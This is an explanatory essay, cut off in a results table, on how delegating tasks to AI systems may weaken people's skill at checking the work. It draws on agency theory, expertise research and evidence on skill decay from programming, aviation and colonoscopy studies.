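# How delegating work can erode the ability to check it

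## How delegation can weaken the ability to check

Delegation means handing a task to someone or something else while remaining responsible for the result. Whoever delegates normally has to check the work, which takes skill. People build much of that skill by doing the work themselves, so a person or organisation that delegates it may eventually lose the ability to judge whether it was done well. Writers on automation, firms and government have each described part of this problem, and AI systems that draft, code and analyse have renewed interest in it.

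*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article about human control of AI, describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system and writes none herself. At first, she compares each draft with her memory of the many contracts she once wrote. Any careful reader can spot a wrong date or a garbled clause, but only someone who expects a particular clause will notice that it is missing. The article raises the question of when she would stop noticing such omissions. The lawyer is an illustration, not a case anyone has measured, but she shows how people who stop doing a task may lose the knowledge they need to check it.

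### Principals, agents and the cost of checking

Economists would call the lawyer a principal, the person or body that hands over a task and answers for the result. The agent is whoever or whatever does the task, such as an employee, a contractor, an AI system, or a regulated firm that a government trusts to run its own plant safely. The principal-agent problem arises because the agent may want something different from what the principal wants, and may withhold information. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that a similar problem can arise with an AI system that has no hidden aims, because its designers may have given it an imperfect objective. Any agent can also make mistakes. Verification means finding out whether the work is correct and does what the principal wanted.

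Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, named the costs of this arrangement agency costs. TheoryHub's *agency costs* entry lists the three parts of their definition: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on "bonding" (giving the principal assurances of good conduct), and the loss that remains because their interests still diverge. Verification cost belongs mostly to the monitoring part. It is the time, money and expertise that a principal needs to reach a given chance of catching an error. That chance has to be specified because a less reliable check can take less time, money and expertise.

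Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the cost of verifying a task into a formula:

cost to verify = checker's wage × feedback delay ÷ checker's experience

The feedback delay is the time before it becomes clear whether the work was good, which ranges from milliseconds for a program that fails to compile to years for an investment. Experience shortens the effective wait, since an expert can foresee how the work will turn out. If the lawyer's experience halves while her pay stays the same, her checking costs twice as much. But experienced people are also paid more, and Catalini and his co-authors acknowledge that pay may rise faster than speed, in which case experienced people's checks cost more. The formula has no term for the errors a checker misses, so a novice's quick but useless check can look like a saving. Holding the chance of catching an error fixed corrects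 for this.

### The four claims

The argument that delegation feeds on itself, called the loop from here on, consists of four separate claims:

1. Delegation removes practice.
2. Skill fades without practice.
3. A checker with less skill catches fewer errors, or pays more to catch them.
4. Costlier checking leads to more delegation, not less.

The last claim leads back to the first, since more delegation means even less practice. According to the World Economic Forum article, "Each round of delegation makes the next round of oversight a little thinner."

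The argument needs all four, and each can fail. Delegation removes practice only if nothing replaces it. US rules, for example, bar airline pilots from serving unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite that rule among others and add that simulations or exercises might replace routine work as a source of practice. Practicing by hand costs money because it gives up the speed and volume that made delegation attractive.

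Another reason to doubt that the lawyer's skill will fade is that she still reads contracts all day, which may preserve some of what she learned by writing them. Some work also takes little skill to check. Tomašev and his co-authors contrast mathematical proofs and formally verified code, where a principal can rely on automated checks, with open-ended research, where checking takes expensive labour or a great deal of trust. A principal who delegates only work that can be checked automatically can forget a lot and still know whether the results are right.

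Checkers can also fail for reasons other than lost skill. Gan and Gan distinguish a reviewer whose skill has deteriorated from an expert who has not been following the situation and from a reviewer who defers to the machine. The expert needs a briefing, and the reviewer who defers needs a reason to disagree. The loop concerns the first reviewer, who is attentive and willing to object but no longer sees the error.

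### Why dearer checking might lead to more delegation

The fourth claim is the least obvious, because a principal who can no longer check the work might take it back. If principals generally did so, the damage would be limited. As their skill declined, checking would become more expensive, work would return to the people who used to do it, and their skill would recover. Tomašev and his co-authors describe a similar pressure, arguing that rigorous monitoring and assurance for high-consequence tasks in critical domains add so much to the cost of using an AI agent that human workers may be cheaper. This is a real but partial objection to the loop, since the work may go to another person instead of back to the principal. If a law firm replaces its drafting software with a junior employee, the partner who signs the contracts still drafts no more than before.

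One reply is that losing practice also makes doing the work slower. Suppose that the lawyer needs ten hours to draft a contract, while the AI draft takes the equivalent of one hour of her time and a careful check takes four. Delegating saves five hours. Two years later the careful check takes seven hours, but she would now need fifteen to draft the contract herself. Delegating now saves seven hours, so she has more reason to delegate than at the start, even though checking has become much harder. If she could still draft the contract in ten hours, delegating would save only two, and it would save nothing once the check took more than nine. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the claim depends on whether lost practice adds more hours to doing the work than to checking it.

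*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a version of the loop that involves only the ability to do the work. As AI systems become more capable, cheaper and easier to use, the threshold for delegating a task falls. People then get less practice, their capacity drops, and the threshold falls again, which widens the range of tasks they prefer to hand over. Because this version leaves out checking, it explains why people might delegate more, but not whether they could still judge what they receive.

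Another reply is that a principal can avoid the cost of verification by skipping the check. In Catalini and colleagues' model, each task has a verification budget, the most that anyone would pay to have it checked. When checking costs more than that, firms may still find it profitable to deploy the system unverified, because they keep the gains while the wider economy absorbs much of the risk. This conclusion comes from theory, not from evidence of what firms have done, and it depends on who bears the loss. The paper recommends liability rules because a firm that expected to pay in full for every error would have a much stronger reason to check the work or hold it back.

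The principal may also fail to notice that her reviewing skill has declined. A less skilled reviewer finds fewer errors per hour, which is also what she would see if the agent were improving. She may then check less or give the agent more responsibility because she believes it has improved.

None of these replies shows that the full cycle actually occurs. *The Cognitive Divergence* acknowledges that no longitudinal study has tested the whole cycle, although there is evidence for its parts. Gan and Gan similarly find weaker unaided performance under routine automation in colonoscopy and aviation, but no evidence that isolates the effect of a change in practice on later detection. Formal models can show the conditions under which the cycle would occur, and *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) attributes the long-run risk to the coupling of reliance and skill change, not to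 AI assistance itself.

For advanced AI, the concern is that people may keep deploying useful systems whose work they can no longer judge. Tomašev and his co-authors describe a future in which the human principal can delegate "but not accurately judge the outcome". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers who approve work too readily may also spoil the feedback developers use to train the next systems.

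### The right to decide and control over decisions

A principal who can no longer judge the work usually keeps the power to reject it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides two terms for describing this situation. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information.

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, a principal and an agent face several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. The principal learns the payoffs with probability E, which she can raise by spending more effort, and the agent learns them with probability e. If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent learns them, she accepts his proposal, which Aghion and Tirole call rubber-stamping. She has the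 right to refuse, but accepting is the best she can do in the model without knowing the payoffs, because a blind choice could turn out very badly, while his favourite is likely to be worth something to her.

The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose the principal is informed 60 per cent of the time and the agent 80 per cent. The agent then in effect decides 32 per cent of cases. If the principal's figure drops to 20 per cent, the agent's share doubles to 64 per cent, with no change to the organisation chart or any contract. This gives the fourth claim some support, since a principal who knows less ends up accepting more, but only where the two parties' interests overlap. If the principal believes that the agent wants something very different, it no longer makes sense to accept his proposal on trust.

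In Aghion and Tirole's account, the benefits of an agent's real authority can outweigh the principal's loss of control. An agent who expects to get his way works harder at finding good projects, and a principal with many people under her cannot look into everything. They argue that, in a sense, the best-designed organisations always have overloaded superiors.

Many organisations rely on the right to refuse as a safeguard. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that firms, partnerships and non-profit bodies control agency problems by separating the people who ratify and monitor decisions from those who initiate and carry them out. This separation protects the principal only while the people who ratify decisions know enough to reject them. European data protection law has a similar requirement. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and according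 to the World Economic Forum article, regulators do not accept a token human review as a way to avoid the restriction. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

Aghion and Tirole acknowledge a debt to the German sociologist Max Weber, who made the political version of the point early in the twentieth century. In *Bureaucracy*, he wrote that the political master always stands before the trained official as "a dilettante facing the expert". He applied this to monarchs, elected presidents, parliaments and people voting in referendums. He gave the example of Frederick the Great, whose officials treated his angry decrees abolishing serfdom as the passing ideas of an amateur, so the decrees came to nothing. Weber thought officials also protect their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and that they prefer a parliament that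 is poorly informed and therefore powerless. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) warns against reading such remarks apart from the rest of his work, since his model of bureaucracy is an "ideal type", a deliberate simplification that he did not intend as a description of real offices or a recommendation. Weber left open whether the power of officials was growing in modern states.

Both accounts describe a gap in knowledge at a given moment. Aghion and Tirole's basic model involves a single decision, and how hard it is for the principal to inform herself is fixed in advance. In the loop, this difficulty depends on history, because each task she delegates today makes it harder to be informed about similar tasks later. Weber came closer to describing a gradual change. He wrote of a ruler who "increasingly turns into" a dilettante, but he attributed this to the growth and specialisation of government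 business, not to the loss of a skill the ruler had once practised. He also recorded a remedy, in which rulers surrounded themselves with councils of experts and used one expert to keep another in check. The method was slow, and Weber observed that it gave way when governments needed quick and unambiguous decisions.

### Three levels of loss

"Losing the ability to check" can mean three things. The first is that a person forgets a skill. This may happen to the lawyer, but because she once had the skill, she can try to recover it by drafting again.

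An organisation can lose the ability to check work when the people who understand it leave. Suppose the only two partners at a law firm who know how to draft a certain kind of contract retire. They still have their knowledge, and so do people at other firms, but nobody left at this firm can tell a good draft from a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues regard this as a deeper problem than the fatigue or rustiness of individual reviewers, because no one who remains understands the work well enough to oversee it. The firm can hire a replacement, but choosing one well requires some of the knowledge that left with the partners.

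A profession can stop training successors. In many fields, beginners learn by doing routine work beside experts, and they pick up which details matter. If every firm automates that work, each saves money, but fewer people become experts. Catalini and his co-authors call this the Missing Junior Loop, and they think simulated practice could fill the gap if it were realistic enough and someone paid for it. Without it, the shortage would take years to show. A test of today's lawyers would find nothing wrong, because they learned to draft before the change. The loss would appear as they retired, and by then a firm that needed a competent checker could not simply hire one from a competitor.

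## Deciding which skills a checker needs

The loop's third claim is that a less skilled checker catches fewer errors or needs more effort to catch them, but it doesn't specify which skill the checker needs. Doing skill is the ability to perform a task unaided, and checking skill is the ability to detect errors in someone else's work. Delegation takes away practice at doing, so it weakens checking only where checking skill depends on doing skill. If the two were unrelated, law partners who forgot how to draft contracts could still review them as well as before.

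### Checking without being able to do

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose you need two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 8,051. If you try dividing by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, you find a factor on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. For a number hundreds of digits long, there may be no practical way to find the factors, but a computer can still multiply them in an instant.

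Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so that a program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The reader then doesn't have to be able to find the proof, or even follow it, but she must still understand the theorem, because the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Software buyers face the same problem with automated tests. A payroll program can pass every test and still underpay people who join mid-month, if nobody thought to test for that. The checker still has to know what a correct result would be, and people may learn some of that by doing the work.

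A music critic can hear that a pianist rushed a passage without being able to play it. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) give the example of a householder judging whether a tiler has laid the tiles properly, which they call technical connoisseurship. The householder can judge only what is visible, so they can spot crooked lines but not missing waterproofing behind the tiles.

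The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a stronger argument against the third claim. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they describe "interactional expertise", which is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. People acquire it by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins and Evans contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, and claim that interactional experts can match practitioners' understanding when they make technical judgements.

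Collins's best example is his own experience. He spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and in 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough, and that the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the larger detector would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that new sources of noise might appear, but he regarded them as a technical nuisance and did not change his mind. Collins had found an untested assumption in an expert's argument without ever having built a detector, though he was drawing on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist.

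After nearly a decade in the field, Collins also passed an "imitation game", in which judges tried to tell his answers from those of gravitational-wave physicists. The organisers barred mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The game tests whether someone can talk like an insider, not whether they can find a mistake in a calculation. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans now call the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

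Managers of large physics projects provide a more practical test, because they have to act on their judgements. *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'* (Collins and Sanders, 2007) discusses interviews with two directors who had to make technical decisions about sciences in which they had never done research. It concludes that such directors combine interactional expertise with "referred expertise", which is experience carried over from another field. Collins and colleagues later divided referred expertise into technical knowledge and knowledge of how scientists behave. Technical knowledge from one field, such as high-energy physics, helps in another, such as gravitational waves, only if the person also learns to speak the new field's language. Knowledge of how scientists behave helps managers judge what they are told. Experienced managers know that people who champion one approach often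 insist that it is simple and ready to use and that its rivals will fail, and they learn when to discount these claims.

Two interviews are limited evidence, and managers of this kind have technical experience. Gary Sanders, who co-wrote the 2007 paper, studied under the particle physicist Sam Ting before gaining project experience at Los Alamos, according to an interview in CERN Courier. The managers' example suggests that people can judge work in a field close to their own, but it is much weaker evidence that people who have never done anything similar can judge it.

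A review in American Scientist criticized Collins and Evans's book for giving jurors, officials and patients no way to tell how much interactional expertise is enough. Collins and Evans have since suggested that people ask themselves whether they could pass as practitioners if questioned only on the technical substance of the field and, if not, which questions they couldn't answer. A principal could use this test to identify the work she should not approve alone, which is any work she couldn't answer questions about. Another of their tests is whether a person knows which publications insiders take seriously. A clear explanation can make outsiders feel that they understand a subject when they don't, so a principal who reads only well-written summaries may think she understands more than she does.

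Collins and Evans also suggest that this fluency would fade or become distorted without continued contact with people who do the work, although they say the idea needs testing. If they are right, someone who stops practising can remain a good judge as long as her colleagues keep doing the work, but her judgement would deteriorate if they delegated it too.

### Errors that only a practitioner would expect

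The argument that checkers need to be able to do the work themselves rests on errors that leave nothing odd on the page. An engineer might size a drain using rainfall figures for the wrong region. The arithmetic would be correct, so a reader who checked only that would approve the design. Someone who had sized drains in that area might notice that the pipe looked too small. Omissions, like the missing clause in the lawyer's contract, are another error of this kind.

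Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial AI review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. This suggests that some omissions are very hard to find from the text alone, but because the reviewers were machines, it doesn't show whether a practising psychologist would have noticed the gaps.

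Human experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that evaluates teaching videos, researchers planted errors in the system's output and asked experts how far they agreed with it. If low agreement counts as a catch, the experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They caught 55 per cent of the errors that were four points out, but only 29 per cent of those that were two points out. They rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often seemed to recognise that something was wrong.

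Few recent studies measure error detection separately from performance in this way, and this one did not compare experts who still do the work with experts who have stopped. That comparison would test the third claim most directly. The experts' results do show that people who know a subject well can still miss errors in it.

### What engineers learned with and without an AI assistant

A randomised trial addresses the question more directly, because it varied how much of the work people did themselves and then tested skills that a checker needs. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers who used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several operations at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, writing a timer that ran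 alongside other functions and retrieving records when some might be missing. All could read the instructions and search the web. Half also had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write a complete and correct solution on request.

Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on diagnosing errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code so that syntax errors, which are easy to fix with a search, would not affect the scores. The quiz was therefore closer to a test of checking code than of writing it.

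Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, gives average quiz scores of 50 per cent for the group with the assistant and 67 per cent for the group without it. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, although it describes this as 17 per cent. The difference was substantial, at roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, too little to distinguish from chance. The group without it learned more even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with the assistant finished.

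The largest gap was on diagnosing errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, which makes it weaker evidence than the overall result, but they offer a plausible explanation. The median engineer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median engineer with it, so those without it had more chance to learn what errors in Trio look like by fixing their own. Retyping the assistant's code did not seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as people who pasted it.

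How people used the assistant also mattered, or at least went along with large differences in their scores:

| How engineers used the assistant | Number | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
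| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% |

The engineers who relied on the assistant to find their errors did worst. But these groups were very small, and people chose how they worked, so the weaker learners may simply have asked for more help.

The trial measured a failure to learn something new. Nobody knew Trio at the start, so they had no skill in it to lose, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. The trial therefore provides no evidence that experienced programmers who stop writing code lose the ability to review it. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, suggesting that AI may speed up work people already know how to do but hinder them from learning new skills, and it leaves the longer-term effect open. The quiz also differs from real reviewing because someone answering a debugging question usually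 knows that the code contains an error, whereas a reviewer first has to suspect one.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several other trials, which had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants across several trials, found that assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42. The gains in the first study were mostly among people who asked for explanations, and the harm in the second was mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. This fits Shen and Tamkin's pattern, although again people chose how to use the tool. These results don't support a conclusion as broad as "using AI prevents learning", and none of them shows how AI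 use affects people's ability to find errors in someone else's work.

A manager may not see from the finished product whether a worker has the skills used to make it. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that people can perform at a high level by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves. A junior programmer who delivers working code on time may therefore be unable to find the fault when the code stops working.

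### Three questions to ask about a task

The skill a checker needs depends on the task. Before delegating one, a principal can ask three questions in order:

1. Is there a cheap objective test of whether the work is right?
2. If not, do errors show themselves soon, before they do much harm?
3. If not, does judging the result require knowing how people produce it?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, she can usually let her own skill at doing the work lapse. If both answers are no but the third is yes, she needs to keep the skill or stay close to someone who has it. If all three answers are no, she can judge the work by looking at it, as with an illustration for a poster.

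*Company figures* have a quick, objective test. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a brief that gives revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. In the paper's example, checking one figure against the company's official filings takes three minutes, so checking all nine takes 27. A missed error wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5 per cent. When the researchers gave this job to an AI reviewer, it caught 48 per cent of the faulty drafts with three lookups and all of them with nine. A human checker needs to be able to read a company filing, but doesn't need to have written such a brief. The lookups cannot show whether net income was the right figure to ask for.

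*A restaurant's fish order* has no such test in advance, but errors soon appear. Suppose the owner lets a forecasting program decide how much to buy for Saturday. By Sunday morning she knows whether the kitchen ran out or threw fish away, and a bad order has cost her at most one evening's profit. She can judge the program by its results without being able to forecast demand herself. This works less well when the damage is slower to appear, as when regular customers stop coming because the fish is no longer fresh.

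A contract for the sale of a bakery is harder to check. An AI system might produce a clear, consistent draft that leaves out any promise by the seller not to open another bakery nearby. No quick test will show that the contract protects the buyer, and the omission may not matter until the seller opens a shop across the road two years later. The lawyer has to notice that the clause is missing, and she is more likely to do so if she has drafted similar sales before. She can partly protect herself by listing the clauses she expects while she still remembers them, which also gives later reviewers a quick test for those clauses. But a sale with unusual terms may need a clause she didn't think to list.

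Many tasks need more than one kind of check. In the bakery contract, an assistant can compare the price and dates with what the parties agreed, so the lawyer can safely delegate that check. But she needs to stay in practice at deciding which clauses a particular sale requires.

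## Measuring how fast unused skill fades

If the lawyer delegates nearly all her drafting, she rarely uses the skill she needs to notice a missing clause. The second claim behind the loop is that such skills fade. The best-known argument for this claim comes from industrial control rooms, where operators had begun to monitor processes they used to control by hand.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who consider human operators unreliable and therefore automate as much of the operators' work as they can. The operators keep whatever the designers couldn't automate, which often includes taking over when something goes wrong. On normal days they only watch, so they get no practice at controlling the process. When they have to take over, the process is probably already behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual.

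An experienced operator can raise the temperature in a tank smoothly with a few adjustments, whereas a beginner overcorrects and the temperature swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that lack of practice can turn the first operator into the second, because he loses his fine judgement of how far to move a control and when. If the temperature swings, he also can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction.

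Bainbridge argued that knowledge of how the process works also fades, because people recall things more easily when they use them often. They build this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

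Her reasoning is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how fast skill is lost. The studies she cited on manual control showed that beginners and experienced operators perform differently, but not that experienced operators turn back into beginners, or how long that would take.

### How to test for a loss of skill

To find out whether a skill has faded, someone has to test people without AI, repeat the test later, and compare the results with those of people who kept practising. Suppose a law firm lets ten of its twenty lawyers delegate all their drafting to AI. Before the change, every lawyer works without AI to review 20 contracts that each lack one necessary clause. Lawyers in both groups find an average of 14 omissions. A year later, with a new set of contracts, the lawyers who delegate find an average of 10 and the others find 13.

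The first group's score has dropped by four, but the second group's has dropped by one, perhaps because the new contracts were harder. If the groups were otherwise alike, delegation accounts for a drop of about three. The firm could make it more likely that the groups are alike by drawing lots to decide who delegates. It should also include some complete contracts, since otherwise a lawyer who marked every contract as incomplete would appear to be an excellent reviewer.

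Without the first test, a low score a year later could mean either that a lawyer has lost a skill or that she never had it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls these de-skilling and never-skilling, and the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial are an example of never-skilling. Asking people how good they are can't replace a test. *AI as Teammate* cites a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95 per cent overestimated their performance with simulated patients. Experienced professionals may judge themselves more accurately, but a firm has no reason to rely on that.

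Testing also gives people practice, so a lawyer who struggles with the first contract may have recovered by the tenth. Her average score would then understate how rusty she was at first. The firm should look at the first few contracts separately and record how long each one took, because she might find as many omissions as before but take much longer. She should also receive the background to each deal, since the firm could otherwise mistake a lack of information for a lack of skill. Manual operators also prepared before taking control of a process. Bainbridge noted that they would arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing.

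### How quickly trained skills fade

Psychologists have run many experiments in which people learn a task, stop doing it, and take a test later. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined 178 results from these experiments, covering 8,719 people. The researchers measured the loss of skill in standard deviations, a unit based on the spread of people's scores.

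| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

These losses are large. The paper's abstract gives the loss after more than a year as 1.4 standard deviations, slightly above the figure in the table. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person by then does worse than about 92 per cent of the group did at the end of training. The paper describes this as performing at less than 92 per cent of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound much smaller than it is.

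The table is a poor guide to how fast any particular skill will fade. People seem to have lost more after a week than after two months, probably because each row combines different studies of different tasks. Arthur and his co-authors concluded that longer gaps lead to greater losses, but they found their data too uneven to fit a curve.

The kind of skill made a clearer difference. Cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, showed an average loss of 1.15, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. Checking is mostly cognitive and depends on accuracy, so it relies on the kinds of skill that faded more. These comparisons are rough, however, because they combine gaps of every length and most of the cognitive tasks were also scored on accuracy.

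In a newer and larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Ackerman (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve some physical movement. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Both analyses suggest that a person can keep working at a good pace after the quality of the work has begun to slip, so a manager who judges a rusty employee by speed could easily miss the change.

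These rates can't be applied directly to the lawyer. About 88 per cent of the results in Arthur's analysis came from laboratories, where people had typically just learned the task, whereas she has drafted contracts for years. Earlier reviews concluded that continuing to practise a task after first getting it right was the most important protection against forgetting, although only 30 of the results in Arthur's analysis included information about this. She also still works with contracts, while the people in these experiments stopped doing their tasks. Both differences suggest that she would lose her skill more slowly. But her skill is cognitive, and cognitive skills seem to fade faster. Neither analysis measured how well people find errors in someone else's work.

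A year before publishing the newer analysis, Ackerman and Tatel (2024) wrote in *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* that definitive answers about how much skill people retain "remain elusive". They blamed problems with study design, measurement and interpretation.

### Pilots and automated flight

Airline pilots are closer to the lawyer's position because they stay in the job while automation does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked them what they were thinking about.

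The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the usual aids, they made more frequent and more serious mistakes in tracking the aircraft's position, deciding the next navigational step, and recognising instrument failures. A pilot needs these skills to notice that the automation is taking the aircraft to the wrong place.

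Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often while the automation was on also tended to do worse on these tasks. Following the flight closely may keep a pilot's thinking in practice even when she isn't touching the controls. If so, the lawyer might protect her skill by deciding which clauses she expects before she opens the AI system's draft. But the study can't show that mind-wandering caused the problems, since weaker pilots might be more likely to lose interest. It also tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it can't show how much they had forgotten.

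Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found a clearer weakness in manual control. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a runway approach by hand, using only basic instrument readings, and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. The pilots were captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots make far fewer flights a month, so they get fewer chances to land.

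The long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Flying short-haul or long-haul predicted performance better than rank did, and recent practice mattered more than total flying experience or the time since flight school. A principal choosing a reviewer therefore has reason to ask when a candidate last did the work, as well as how many years she has spent in the field. The study compared the two groups but had no earlier test of their skills, and long-haul pilots also fly different aircraft, so some of the gap may not be due to practice.

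The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Casner's team found manual control "mostly intact", which is consistent with small losses, and exact measurements of the flight path can reveal errors that would barely affect a grade. Together, the studies are good evidence that pilots with little recent practice fly less precisely, and weaker evidence that automation erodes the thinking pilots need to supervise it.

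### The colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now mark suspicious areas on the screen, but the doctor still has to spot the growths they miss. Checking the AI therefore takes nearly the same skill as doing the examination without it.

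Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced one of these systems in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those from about three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

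Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else could explain the result. The most serious possibility is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The reason for referral was missing for more than a third of the patients in the main comparison,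 so the researchers could not fully check whether the two groups were alike.

The results with AI make it more plausible that the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. Doctors using the system in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Budzyń and his co-authors cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points, which would suggest a rate of about 36 per cent. The researchers offer another explanation for the difference, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in those trials had already become worse at working without it.

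Chance may also have inflated some of the early results. The two centres with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls, as one would expect if they had just had an unusually good three months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. This study was the only one in which the review found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI.

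Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń's team suggest that they came to rely on the system and were less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of the ability to recognise an adenoma. This reading fits the fact that the doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, which gave them plenty of practice. The researchers also argue, in defending their short study period, that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. A further experiment could help to separate the two explanations by reminding doctors on some days that the system is off and that someone will audit their results. An immediate recovery on those days would suggest a lapse of attention, because a lost skill would take practice to regain.

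A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The Polish study counted adenomas instead, so the rates in the table can be compared within each row but not between countries.

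| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

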